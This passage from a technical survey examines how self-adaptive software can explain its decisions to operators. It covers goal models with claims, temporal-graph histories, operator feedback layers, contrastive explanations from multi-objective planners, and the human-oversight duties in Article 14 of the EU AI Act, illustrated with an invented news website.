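Two later proposals extend the framework. According to Beyer and colleagues, Michael and colleagues added a digital twin, a software counterpart of a physical system, which analyses the system and acts as its explaining module. They envision explanations in natural language for different groups of users. Schwammberger, who also worked on the original framework, uses a causal diagram, which records what causes what. Her design changes the diagram while the system runs and derives explanations from it in a restricted form of natural language. Her example is autonomous urban transport.

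Beyer and colleagues describe the original framework as largely conceptual, with only a partial prototype. They also call the digital-twin version largely conceptual and the causal-diagram version a theoretical concept. MAB-EX is therefore useful mainly as a list of the parts an explaining system needs. It does not yet provide evidence that the parts work together under load, or that operators understand the results. The tree has the most practical experience behind it because of the earlier work on remote vehicles.

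### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

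The article covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and electricity supply. The second is AI in certain products that need an independent assessment under EU product law. A learned controller that keeps a power grid safe could qualify, but the news website would not. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

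These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products.

Article 14 does not require an explanation of every decision, though an operator could hardly interpret some outputs correctly without one. Leue and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Walke, Bennek and Winkler found the Act too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability. That analysis predates the final text, but Article 14 as adopted still sets no time limit for understanding an output and no minimum score for overseers, so providers will have to choose their own.

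## Explanations from goal models and recorded history

In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues (2012) proposed basing explanations on the model of the system's requirements, which engineers may already have, rather than building an explanation model from scratch. They argued that operators and support staff can follow an explanation in terms of requirements more easily than a record of which components the software replaced. As far as they knew, nobody had discussed self-explanation for self-adaptive systems before.

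### Goals, softgoals and claims

A goal model is a diagram of a system's goals and the alternative ways of achieving them. Bencomo and colleagues introduce theirs with an imagined robot vacuum cleaner, whose goal is to clean an apartment. It can clean at night, which lowers energy costs, or when the apartment is empty, which may be during the day.

The model also contains softgoals, which a system can meet to varying degrees. The robot's two softgoals are to keep energy costs down and to avoid tripping people. Lines in the diagram show whether each way of cleaning helps or hurts each softgoal. Cleaning at night keeps energy costs down but creates a hazard for anyone who gets up in the dark, while cleaning when the apartment is empty avoids that hazard but raises energy costs. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer either.

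The designers break the tie with a recorded assumption, which Bencomo and colleagues call a claim. Here the claim is "no tripping hazard". If it holds, the drawback of cleaning at night disappears, so the robot should clean then.

Nobody can check the claim "no tripping hazard" before the robot is in somebody's home, so the designers break it down into smaller claims that sensors can check. If the light level stays constant, presumably nobody has got up, and if the robot detects no shock, presumably nobody has bumped into it. When somebody turns on a light, the claim about the light level fails and so does "no tripping hazard", so the robot reschedules its cleaning for when the apartment is empty.

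Suppose the owners notice that the robot costs more to run than they expected. It could explain that it has to avoid tripping people, and that it hasn't been able to clean at night because the occupants keep turning on the lights. In the story, the owners understand this but still dislike the bill, so they ask for a robot that gives up on night cleaning only after two interrupted nights in a row. The explanation is useful because it reveals an assumption the owners can dispute.

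The invented news website also rests on an unwritten assumption. A weight of 2 on images makes sense only if readers can do without them. The designers could record this assumption as a claim and attach a condition that software can check, such as "no editor has marked an image on this page as essential". If an editor marked the evacuation maps as essential during the flood, that would refute the claim and give the site a reason to keep its images. Claims could therefore prevent some bad decisions as well as explain them, but only where the designers noticed their assumptions.

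### One adaptation on a flooding river

The real-world case study is GridStix, a network of sensors for predicting floods, with installations on the River Ribble in England and the River Dee in Wales. Each node measures depth and flow, helps compute a forecast and passes results towards a gateway. The nodes run on batteries and solar panels. They can communicate by WiFi, which reaches further and so gives each node more routes to the gateway, or by Bluetooth, which uses less power.

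Environmental scientists divided the river's behaviour into three states: quiet, high flow and flood. Saving energy is the priority when the river is quiet, but resilience is the priority in high flow and flood because losing nodes would make the forecast less accurate. The designers therefore chose WiFi for those two states and recorded the claim "Bluetooth too risky". They had only laboratory measurements, and the installation on the Ribble showed that river banks, rain and trees also affected the radio signals considerably.

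The claim has two supports, and both have to hold. One is that the river is above a safe depth or soon will be. The other is that Bluetooth breaks up the network more than WiFi does, or that there is too little data to say otherwise. The Ribble installation had closed by the time of the study, so the researchers ran GridStix in a simulator built from several months of field data. One adaptation went like this:

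1. GridStix collected enough data to show that Bluetooth broke up the network no more than WiFi did.
2. This refuted one of the two supports, and with it the claim that Bluetooth was too risky.
3. The software re-evaluated the part of the goal model that concerns transmitting data. Taking power use and resilience together, Bluetooth now came out ahead.
4. The software selected Bluetooth in the goal model, and replaced the WiFi component with the Bluetooth one in the running network.

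Bencomo and colleagues summarise an explanation as *why = {what, how, history}*. In this case, the *what* is the longer network lifetime that people could observe, the *how* is the use of Bluetooth instead of WiFi in high flow and flood, and the *history* contains the measurements that refuted the claim. An operator could read the result as "The network changed to Bluetooth to save power, because measurements showed that this would not make it less resilient."

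Bencomo and colleagues write that a single false condition at the bottom is enough to refute a claim, but their formula requires both conditions in a support to be false. Under the formula, WiFi stays on if the river is shallow but rising fast. The adaptation described above follows the formula.

The monitoring, re-evaluation and change of radio all ran in the simulator. With 30% cloud cover, the network lasted about 250 hours with claims and about 180 without. Above roughly 40% cloud, the claims brought no benefit. These figures measure the adaptation, not the explanation. Bencomo and colleagues put together the explanation of the switch themselves, and they only hypothesise that such models can explain behaviour to people. They also limit the method to systems that choose among options fixed at design time.

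Like the executable scenarios for driver assistance, their approach derives explanations from the same model used to choose the action, so the explanations are likely to be faithful.

### Keeping every version of the model

A goal explains the purpose of an adaptation but not its cause. A failed claim adds the immediate trigger, but a goal model in memory describes only the present, so operators can't use it to find out whether the same claim failed last week or whether the change that followed helped. Bencomo and colleagues included a history of events in their formula but didn't develop a way to search it.

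Garcia Dominguez, Bencomo and colleagues argued in *Towards History-Aware Self-Adaptation with Explanation Capabilities* (2019) that a self-adaptive system must be able to examine its own history, and that storing and querying this history is difficult. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues added in *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (2020) that some systems compress their history so heavily that users can no longer recover what a decision was based on.

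They solve this by storing each state of the runtime model as a version in a temporal graph database. A graph database stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as edges, and a temporal one also records when each node and edge appeared, changed or disappeared. The database they use, Greycat, saves space by storing only the nodes that changed at each moment.

On the news website, one version could contain a node for the decision to drop images, with edges to the traffic reading, the weights and the two tactics, scored 2.6 and 2.8. If only the traffic changed in the next cycle, the database would store a new traffic node and reuse the rest. A plain list of response times would take less space, but it would not connect a decision to the readings that led to it.

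Parra-Ullauri and colleagues designed a general template for these records. It links each decision to the system's goals, the observations at the time, the available actions and the estimated value of each action. The records therefore include the rejected actions, which are needed to answer questions such as "why not add servers?"

A time-aware query searches across versions instead of reading only the latest one. The query language that the researchers use has terms for patterns in time, such as "always", "never", "when" and "until". Suppose the website's operator wants to know, "When did this last happen, and did it help?" A query for that could run as follows:

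1. Go back through the versions before tonight's, and find the latest decision to drop images when traffic was within 10% of its present level.
2. Read the response time just before that decision and ten minutes after it.
3. Return both times with the date, the change in traffic over those ten minutes, and anything an operator did in the meantime.

An invented answer might be "This happened last Tuesday at 20:10. Response time fell from 1.5 to 0.6 seconds, and traffic fell by a third. No operator took action." The operator learns that the site has dropped images before and that pages became faster. It is less certain that dropping the images made them faster, because the fall in traffic would also have helped.

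### From forensic to live explanation

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues set out a four-stage plan. In the first stage, forensic explanation, software turns the system's logs into a temporal graph after the run has ended, and people search the graph. In the second, live explanation, the graph grows while the system runs, and people can query it at any time. The third stage lets a person or another program steer the system. In the fourth, the system uses its history in its own decisions. By 2020 the researchers had built the tools for the first two stages.

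The tests used a simulated network for remote data mirroring, which copies data between servers so that a failure does not destroy it. The network can connect its servers in a minimum spanning tree, which uses less energy, or in a redundant topology, which is more reliable. The managing system can't directly observe whether its requirements for energy and reliability are being met, so it uses imperfect readings to estimate the probability that they are. It then chooses a topology by looking ahead through possible future readings.

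A choice made this way can look wrong at first, like starting a server before the website seems to need one. The researchers wrote a query to find past decisions that made matters worse in the short term but improved them later. It matches cases where a requirement was below its target, fell further after the decision, and then rose above its starting level. In a run of 2,000 timeslices (rounds of decision-making), the query found 29 such cases. In one, the estimated probability of meeting the reliability requirement fell from 0.852 to 0.841 and then rose to 0.935.

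The idea is to show these examples to a user who worries about a fall in performance. They could reassure an operator without good reason, because the query returns only cases where performance recovered. An operator deciding whether to intervene also needs to know how many times it did not. If performance recovered in 29 of 30 cases, waiting is sensible, but if it recovered in 29 of 300, waiting probably isn't. The same database could supply both counts.

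Live explanation added much less running time in the 2020 version than in the 2019 version. With the 2019 version, a run of 1,000 timeslices took 94.65 minutes instead of 18.25, partly because the software kept writing models to disk and reading them back. The 2020 version avoided these disk operations, and its run of 2,000 timeslices took 37.49 minutes without any history and 43.54 minutes (16% more) with the graph and a query after every timeslice.

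Most of the remaining overhead came from queries that searched the whole history each time and slowed as it grew. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues reduced it with timeline annotation, in which the software marks situations of interest as they happen so that later queries can retrieve the marked situations directly. The run then took 38.36 minutes, 2% longer than without history. The median query time fell from 162 to 12 milliseconds, although the database grew from 5 to 14 megabytes.

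Annotation works only for situations that somebody specified in advance. An operator with an unexpected question has to wait for a full search, though the slowest search on this system took less than half a second.

### Letting the operator steer

In 2022, the group added controls for the operator. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, in *History-Aware Explanations*, describe an explanatory and feedback layer that sits on top of the MAPE-K loop. It has three components:

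- **Filter.** This stores selected data from the monitoring, analysis and planning steps in a temporal graph.
- **Explain.** This queries the graph and presents the results as text or charts.
- **Feedback.** This lets the operator change the system's priorities or, in principle, choose an action directly.

The researchers tried the layer on the data-mirroring network, now with minimum targets for the estimated probability of meeting each requirement: 0.8 for cost, 0.9 for reliability and 0.75 for performance. The network's initial priorities favoured the minimum spanning tree, which worked well while conditions were stable.

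The network began losing data packets at timeslice 324 of a 1,000-timeslice simulation. Reliability fell below its target, but the managing system kept choosing the minimum spanning tree because its priorities had not changed. The user's screen showed the topology in use, the targets, and how well the network was meeting each requirement over time. At timeslice 646, the user started to raise the priority of reliability. The software displayed a short text about the likely relevance of that change, and the user went ahead. Average reliability then rose to its target. Cost and performance became slightly worse but still met their targets.

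This decision was correct by the system's own priorities but bad by its owners' standards. The record of past reliability made the problem visible, and the controls let the user fix it. But 322 timeslices passed between the first losses and the change, and the experiment doesn't show how soon an operator with other work would have noticed. Only developers of the mirroring system, all from the researchers' own team, evaluated the layer.

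Changing a priority also affects decisions other than the one the operator wants to reverse. If the news website's operator raised the weight on images from 2 to 2.5, the site would keep its images, because the choice reverses at 2.4. This would help during the flood. But if the operator forgot to lower the weight afterwards, the site would also keep its images on ordinary football evenings, at an extra cost of $2 an hour.

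The layer records whether a person or the system made each decision, so a later query could find the forgotten change. The record could also help calculate catch rates and false-veto rates, once somebody had judged which decisions were bad.

The design could undermine oversight because it gives operators full controls only if they meet conditions for opportunity, willingness and capability, the three factors that Cámara and colleagues used to model human participation. In the experiment, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues assumed an ideal user, attentive, experienced and under little stress. Strict conditions could lock out a stressed operator during an emergency, when the need to intervene may be greatest. A warning that still let the operator proceed would be safer.

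### ETeMoX: storing only selected moments

The mirroring network makes about one decision a second and needs little storage. Systems that learn by trial and reward can produce far more data, since each step may change what they have learned. *Event-driven temporal models for explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2021) presents ETeMoX, which handles this by filtering the data before it reaches the temporal graph, so that the database stores only the moments that match a chosen pattern.

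The filter uses complex event processing, which detects patterns in a stream of data as it arrives. A pattern can be as simple as "every tenth step" or describe a situation, such as a drone choosing an action other than the one it rates highest. One component translates the learner's logs into a common format before filtering, and another queries the stored history afterwards. Because the learner only has to publish its logs, ETeMoX can work with different learning algorithms, although developers have to write a translator for each new system.

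The test system simulated two drones that carry mobile-phone base stations and learn where to fly to connect as many of 1,050 users as possible. The researchers trained the drones with three algorithms, Q-learning, SARSA and DQN. Q-learning and SARSA keep a table with the estimated value of each action in each situation, while DQN estimates those values with a neural network. Each training run produced 40,000 versions of the model. The query calculated the average number of connected users in each training episode. The ranges below cover the three algorithms.

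| History stored | Versions | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 40,000 | 126–162 MB | 42–43 s |
| Every 10th step | 4,000 | 15–24 MB | 4.6–4.8 s |
| Every 100th step | 400 | 1.7–1.9 MB | 0.34–0.38 s |
| Every 500th step | 80 | 0.46–0.95 MB | 0.08–0.09 s |

The earlier requirement for the news website was that its screen show an explanation within five seconds. Searching the full history would take far too long, but searching only every tenth step would be just fast enough.

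Sampling every 500th step gave averages that differed significantly from those of the full history, but sampling every 10th or 100th step did not. With only ten episodes per algorithm, though, the test could easily have missed a difference. Sampling every 10th step still let developers identify the same best episode for each algorithm.

An operator usually wants to know about a particular decision, and sampling is much less suited to that. If the website stored only every tenth cycle, its history could lack nine out of ten decisions to drop images. A filter that stored every configuration change, with the readings just before and after it, would help the operator more than a regular sample of the same size.

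Parra-Ullauri and colleagues also tried a filter that stored only the moments when a learner explored, meaning it tried an action other than the one it currently rated highest in order to learn more. These moments made up 562 of the 40,000 versions for Q-learning, 3,195 for SARSA and 3,126 for DQN. The filter selected the same moments as a search of the full history, and the databases took up between 9 and 21 megabytes.

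Knowing that a drone was exploring helps explain an odd movement. The logs don't label exploration, so the filter infers it from the values of the actions. If two actions tie for the highest value, the filter can misclassify an exploratory move as an ordinary one. The stored moments also showed less accurately how many users the drones connected, so a history selected to answer one question may be poorly suited to another.

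Some queries were too complex to answer quickly enough for an operator to use during an incident. One searched for handovers, in which a user's phone switches from one drone to the other within three steps. It compared every user's signals at every step, which took from 15 minutes for Q-learning to more than two hours for DQN.

These experiments took place while the drones were training, and the intended readers were developers and users who know reinforcement learning well. Parra Ullauri's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Temporal Models For History-Aware Explainability In Self-Adaptive Systems*, likewise describes the architecture as a help to developers validating and improving their systems. An operator in the middle of a traffic spike will not write a database query, so somebody would have to prepare the common questions in advance and assign each one to a button.

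### Sequence and cause

Explanations based on a system's history are open to the objection that one event can follow another without being caused by it. *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo, 2021) summarises a system's behaviour as a graph whose nodes are events and whose edges show how they relate in time. An operator could easily read an arrow in such a graph as "led to" when it means only "came before". The group also describes its temporal graphs as "causally connected". In research on runtime models, this term means that the model changes when the system does, not that it identifies the causes of events.

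The objection is weak for questions about why the system made a decision. A good record contains exactly the readings, weights and option values from which the managing system calculated its choice. An operator can see from the stored scores of 2.6 and 2.8 why the news website dropped its images, without guessing from the order of events. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues describe other work that makes the links between a decision and what led to it more explicit. Reynolds and colleagues record who or what made each change to a runtime model and during which activity, and Mouline and colleagues connect adaptations to the requirements behind them.

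It is much stronger when the question is whether a decision helped. In the data-mirroring example where the reliability estimate recovered from 0.841 to 0.935, the network used the minimum spanning tree throughout. That is the less reliable of the two topologies, so the recovery may have been due more to network conditions than to the decision. The query selects only moments when a requirement is already below target, so it will also find some recoveries that would have happened anyway. The result also doesn't show how the redundant topology would have performed.

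The drone study's discussion attributes Q-learning's success partly to its drones having fewer handovers than the others. But the reported counts are 1,784 for Q-learning, 590 for SARSA and 82,176 for DQN. SARSA had the fewest handovers and still connected fewer users than Q-learning, so the number of handovers can't explain the difference between those two.

The 2022 study has a similar gap. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues call their explanations "mostly factual" and leave tracing the cause of the packet loss to future work, although they believe the temporal graph could support it. The user could see that reliability had fallen and that the topology had not changed, which was enough to justify a new priority but not to find a broken router.

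A larger history can help if the operator compares evenings when the website dropped its images with similar evenings when it added servers. These comparisons can still mislead, because the circumstances that determined the site's tactic also affect response time. Choosing a tactic at random whenever the two scores were nearly equal would give fairer evidence, but some decisions would be slightly worse.

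The remaining option is to run a model of the system from the recorded moment with a different action. Greycat can store the results beside the real history because its timeline can branch into parallel versions for what-if simulations. For last Tuesday at 20:10, a simulation could repeat the same fall in traffic but keep the images. If pages still sped up, to 0.6 seconds, then dropping the images had made no difference.

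## Contrastive explanations from a planner

A planner suits contrastive explanation well because it can compute the option it did not choose. Working out what would have happened if the images had been left on during last Tuesday's traffic spike requires a model that can predict the effects of a different action. A planner already has one, because it needs those predictions to choose between actions, and it also has the goals and weights. Software can change the planning problem slightly, have the planner solve it again, and compare the two solutions.

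The most fully developed method comes from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2018), Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan proposed generating verbal explanations for plans that balance several objectives. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), they worked out in full how to compute the alternative plans used for contrast.

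Their example is a robot that drives through a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and keep away from private offices. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives illustrative numbers. The robot picks a route that takes 5 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion on privacy. A more direct route would take 4 minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and much more intrusion. The robot explains its choice by describing the direct route and stating that saving a minute is not worth the added collision risk and intrusion.

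### A model that keeps the concerns apart

An ordinary MDP needs only one cost for each action in each state. That is enough for planning, but a total of 2.6 tells an operator nothing about what it consists of. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask designers to add three things to the model:

- **Types.** Each kind of state variable and action has properties that affect the quality attributes. For the robot, a location is public, semi-private or private, and a move has a distance and a density of obstacles.
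- **One function per quality attribute.** QAᵢ(s, a) is the expected amount of attribute *i* that the system incurs by taking action *a* in state *s*.
- **A vocabulary.** This links each attribute to the words that people use for it.

The planner still needs a single cost to minimise, which it gets by adding up the attributes with weights:

C(s, a) = Σᵢ kᵢ QAᵢ(s, a), where every kᵢ is greater than zero

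The news website's score has this form, with weights of 1 on seconds, 0.5 on dollars per hour and 2 on the share of users without images.

To explain a whole policy π, the software needs the total of each attribute over all the steps that the policy may lead to. It gets this from a second formula, in which the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*:

Jᵢ(s) = QAᵢ(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Jᵢ(s′)

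The expected total from the current state is what this step adds plus the expected total from the next state. Suppose the website decides every ten minutes, and heavy traffic has a five-in-six chance of lasting another ten. Dropping images costs a third of a dollar per step, so the expected cost of the whole spike, J, satisfies J = 1/3 + (5/6)J, which gives J = $2. Using extra servers instead doubles the cost per step, so the expected total is $4.

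This version of the formula suits tasks that end, such as reaching a room or getting through a spike. For systems that run indefinitely, Sukkerd and colleagues use the long-run average per step. A website runs indefinitely, but an operator would learn little about tonight's traffic from an average over months, so treating each spike as a task is more useful.

### Three kinds of attribute

Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of quality attribute because each needs different wording. The website entries below are invented.

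| Kind of attribute | Robot | News website |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | 0.8 expected collisions | 30 expected failed page requests |
| Standard measurement | 10 minutes' expected travel time | $2 expected running cost |
| Non-standard measurement | Not intrusive at five locations, somewhat intrusive at two | Not irritating to readers for 40 minutes, very irritating for 20 |

Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so designers assign penalties, perhaps 1 for a semi-private room and 2 for a private office. A user could not interpret a total of 4, which could come from four semi-private rooms or two private offices. The explanation therefore reports how often each degree of intrusion occurs.

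That is easier to understand, but it leaves out the penalties, which affected the planner's decision. With these numbers, the planner treated one private office as exactly as bad as two semi-private rooms. A user who disagrees with that tradeoff won't find it in the explanation.

### Finding an alternative worth showing

A real system may have thousands of possible policies, most of them bad in every respect. Sukkerd and colleagues compare the chosen policy only with Pareto-optimal ones. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it in one attribute without being worse in another. They look for one such alternative per attribute, as follows:

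1. Take the chosen policy's value for attribute *i*, called Dᵢ, and set a lower target, θᵢ = Dᵢ − δᵢ.
2. Cut the weight on attribute *i* to a small positive number and leave the other weights alone.
3. Solve the planning problem again, with the added condition that Jᵢ must not exceed θᵢ.

The condition in step 3 guarantees the improvement in this attribute, so the planner only has to limit how much the others get worse. The attribute keeps a small weight to break ties. Without that weight, the planner might return a policy even when another was equally good on the other attributes and better on this one.

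The usual way to solve an MDP with such a condition is linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints. The quantities are xₛₐ, the expected number of times the system takes action *a* in state *s*. During the website's spike, *x* is 6 for dropping images, because the spike lasts six steps on average. The constraints ensure that the system leaves every state, except the start and the goal, as often as it enters it.

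Linear programming tends to produce policies that choose actions at random. If the condition required halving the loss of images, for example, the policy would give the website a one-half chance of adding servers every ten minutes. This would meet the target exactly on average, but it would be a strange alternative to show an operator. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out such policies because they are harder to describe and unsuited to decisions that a system carries out only once.

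They do this by turning the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each action in each state gets a switch, Δₛₐ, that is either 0 or 1, and at most one switch per state can be 1. The constraint xₛₐ ≤ X·Δₛₐ forces *x* to zero wherever the switch is off. The constant *X* is large enough that the constraint doesn't limit *x* when the switch is on. Each state that the policy reaches then has one action. Mixed-integer programs are generally harder to solve than ordinary linear ones, which matters if an operator is waiting.

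The size of the improvement, δᵢ, can also be too small or too large. Suppose the website could drop images for any whole percentage of its users, and restoring them cost 4 cents an hour per percentage point. With a tiny δᵢ, the alternative to 50% would be 49%, and the operator would learn only that the site had saved 4 cents an hour. A target of 10% gives a difference of $1.60 an hour, which is large enough for the operator to have an opinion about. But if the site could not get below 20%, a strict target of 10% would produce no alternative.

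The solution is a soft bound, which lets the planner miss the target by an amount vᵢ but imposes a penalty that grows with vᵢ. The new policy must also do no worse on the attribute than the original. In the example, the planner would return 20%. Because the constraints allow a policy that only equals the original, the penalty has to be large enough to make the planner prefer an improvement. On the two-tactic website, with a target of no lost images, a penalty below about 1.2 would make the planner return the option it had already chosen. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of target and penalty to whoever applies the method, and suggest that the target could come from a user's question.

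### The website's answer

The explanation first lists the objectives, the chosen policy's expected value for each, and how much each contributes to the total cost. It then presents each alternative using a sentence template. Software fills in what would improve and by how much, what the alternative is, and what would get worse and by how much. The template ends with the judgement that the improvement does not justify the harm.

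The invented website has only two options, so no solver is necessary. Dropping images already gives the lowest running cost and the fastest pages, and the explanation would simply state that. Only the images can improve:

> I could show images to everyone, but that would cost $2 more an hour and be 0.2 seconds slower. I decided against it because the images are not worth the extra cost and delay.

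This gives the operator something specific to disagree with. An editor who would pay $2 an hour and wait 0.2 seconds to restore images for half the readers must value images more than the site does. If the editor agrees with the other two weights, the editor's weight on images must be above 2.4, the point where the site's choice reverses, and the editor never has to state a number to establish this. Sukkerd and colleagues see revealing such differences as the purpose of the method, and they tested whether people given these explanations could tell when a robot's priorities differed from their own.

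The sentence still leaves out the weights. An operator who guessed that the site dropped the images for speed could read "0.2 seconds slower" as confirmation, although the main reason was to save money. Listing the contributions for both options side by side would correct the mistake, and the software has already calculated them to compare the options.

"I decided against it" is also slightly inaccurate, because the planner may never have considered the alternative separately. The planner found the policy with the lowest total cost, and the software worked out the alternative afterwards for the explanation. The alternative does score worse, so "Adding servers scores worse because…" would be more accurate.

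### Letting the operator pose the contrast

Sukkerd and colleagues' method chooses the alternatives without user input, whereas *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* starts from a user's question. The software turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, solves the restricted problem and compares the new plan with the old one. The user can then accept the new plan, refine the question or give up.

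The method handles seven forms of question. Three of them could look like this on the website:

| Operator's question | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|
| Why drop the images at all? | It may not drop images |
| Why drop images now and not add servers? | It must add servers in the present state |
| Why start a server at 19:50 and not after 20:00? | It may not start one before 20:00 |

The first form was the most common in the study that produced the list, with 75 questions, followed by the second with 35.

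The new plan may be worse than the original, in which case the differences show why the planner avoided it. It may be better, because planners work under time limits and can miss good plans, and the software should then report that the new plan is better. When objectives compete, it may be unclear which plan is better. The planner may also find no plan that satisfies the constraint, which does not prove that none exists.

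The first version of the tool highlighted which actions differed between the two plans but left users to work out how those differences affected the cost. Sukkerd and colleagues' sentences would explain those effects well.

Model restriction also works without assuming that the planner's model is correct or that the user's model matches it, so a user may reasonably conclude that their own plan is better than any the planner has found. The user and the planner do need a shared vocabulary, because the user can't ask about an action that isn't defined in the planner's model.

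The original method uses PDDL 2.1, a planning language in which actions have known effects, but website traffic is less predictable. In 2021, Garlan described work in progress that brings user questions to MDPs. It expresses the user's suggestion as a rule about the order of events, such as "wait until somebody moves the obstacle". Software converts the rule into a small state machine that tracks whether the system has followed the rule so far, then combines it with the MDP so that the planner looks for policies that obey the rule. If the user asks for a particular path that the system can't complete, the planner follows it as far as possible.

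The scope of the constraint matters a great deal on a live system. "Never drop images" changes what the site does every busy evening, so a comparison would mix tonight's outcomes with those of many other nights. "Add servers now, then do whatever is best" limits the comparison to the decision on the operator's screen. It also matches an override most closely, since the managing system keeps running afterwards.

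### Why the alternative is worse

These methods show how much worse an alternative is, but not always why. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery planner asked why it used truck 1 and not truck 2. The answer "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" describes the difference but omits its cause, a weight limit on a bridge.

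Software can look for such causes by abstraction, which means removing a detail from the planning problem so that more plans become possible. It removes the detail both from the original problem and from the version in which the planner has to use truck 2, and solves both again. If the two plans now cost the same, the detail was a cause of the difference. Krarup and colleagues rate an abstraction with two numbers:

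- convergence = 1 − (cost gap after removing the detail ÷ cost gap before)
- perturbation = change in the cost of the best unrestricted plan ÷ its original cost

Removing the weight limit lets truck 2 take the short route, which closes the gap completely, so convergence is 1. Truck 1's plan does not change, so perturbation is 0. Krarup and colleagues consider this combination the most suitable for explanations. The people they studied mostly used abstractions when explaining such differences.

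On the website, the same measures identify the wrong cause. The gap between the options is 2.8 − 2.6 = 0.2. If extra servers made pages just as fast as dropping images does, adding them would score 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 and the gap would close. The best score would still be 2.6, so convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0. Removing the $2 charge for the servers also closes the gap, because adding servers would then be the best option with or without the restriction. But the best score would fall from 2.6 to 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, so perturbation is 0.31.

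The measures therefore favour speed as the explanation, although money counts five times as much in the comparison. They do so only because speed happens to be just large enough to cancel the gap. The explanation would repeat the operator's own mistaken guess. Abstraction works best when an obstacle such as a bridge blocks the alternative, and less well when an option narrowly loses on a weighted sum.

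### Showing the range of trade-offs

One contrast tells the operator that the weight on images is too low for the alternative to win, but not how much higher it would have to be. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, answer that kind of question by running the planner again and again with different weights. Each run adds a row to a table with the weights, the costs and the actions that the policy takes. They recommend at least 200 rows, and use four statistical techniques to make sense of them:

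- **Principal component analysis** replaces many related numbers with a few new ones that capture most of the variation. A plot of the result shows which attributes rise together and which trade off.
- **Multiple correspondence analysis** does something similar for categories, such as which location a robot visits next.
- **Clustering** groups similar policies. Garlan's slides show groups with names such as "the fast" and "the intrusiveness-avoidant".
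- **Decision trees** find the thresholds at which a change in weights changes the behaviour.

A decision tree for the website would branch only once, where the weight on images is 2.4. An operator who saw it would know that the present weight of 2 is close to the point where the site would behave differently.

Wohlrab and colleagues use the example of a robot with two possible routes to illustrate how hard it is to set weights. The shorter route has fewer obstacles but passes through private and semi-private areas. The longer one is riskier but disturbs nobody. With equal weights on time, collisions and intrusiveness, the robot takes the longer route, although the shorter one is better on time and collisions.

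The reason is how the planner puts the attributes on one scale. It measures how far each cost falls below the worst available value, as a fraction of that value. The short route takes 3.414 units of time and the long one takes 4, so the difference is worth only 0.147. Intrusiveness ranges from the worst possible to none at all, so that difference is worth 1. If time and collisions always share the remaining weight equally, the robot switches routes when the weight on intrusiveness passes about 0.24, a threshold few people would guess from the weights alone.

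This approach demands more from its users than a one-sentence explanation does. A domain expert has to select the variables, and reading the resulting plots takes some statistical knowledge. It is better suited to helping the site's owners set the weights, or to reviewing a disputed decision afterwards, than to use during a spike.

*A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (Nilsson, 2023) describes a simpler tool, built at Chalmers University of Technology. It runs in a web browser and shows a map of places a robot can travel between. The user picks a start and a destination and divides a total weight of 1 among travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The tool then finds the lowest-cost route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. It also finds the best route for each attribute alone, draws the routes in different colours and lists their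 costs.

A short text compares the chosen route with the best route for whichever attribute has the highest weight. This is a reasonable guess at the comparison users want, since someone who gives travel time a weight of 0.8 will probably wonder why the robot didn't take the fastest route. The text explains that the chosen route saves more on the other attributes than it loses in time. Users can't select another pair of routes to compare.

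Comparing a decision with the best plan for a single attribute can mislead operators. If only images mattered, the website could restore them by adding two servers or twenty, and both plans would be perfect. An explanation that happened to pick twenty would make the site's decision look much wiser than it was. Sukkerd and colleagues avoid this by keeping the weights on the other attributes, so their planner looks for the least damaging way to restore the images.

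Nilsson's tool also scales the attributes differently, dividing each route's cost by the lowest cost available, so the same weights can mean different things in the two Swedish projects. As written, the formula fails if any route has a cost of zero, as the undisturbing route in the example above does for intrusiveness.

### When the assumptions fail

A weighted sum can't represent every sensible preference. *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning* points out that, with linear weights, the relevant policies are those in the "convex coverage set", which is usually easier to compute than the full set of Pareto-optimal policies. This set contains the policies that score highest under at least one choice of weights, and leaves out Pareto-optimal policies that don't score highest under any.

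Suppose the website gains a compromise, with one extra server and no images for a quarter of its users:

| | Drop images for half | Compromise | Add servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Running cost per hour | $2.00 | $3.20 | $4.00 |
| Share without images | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score, image weight 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Score, image weight 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
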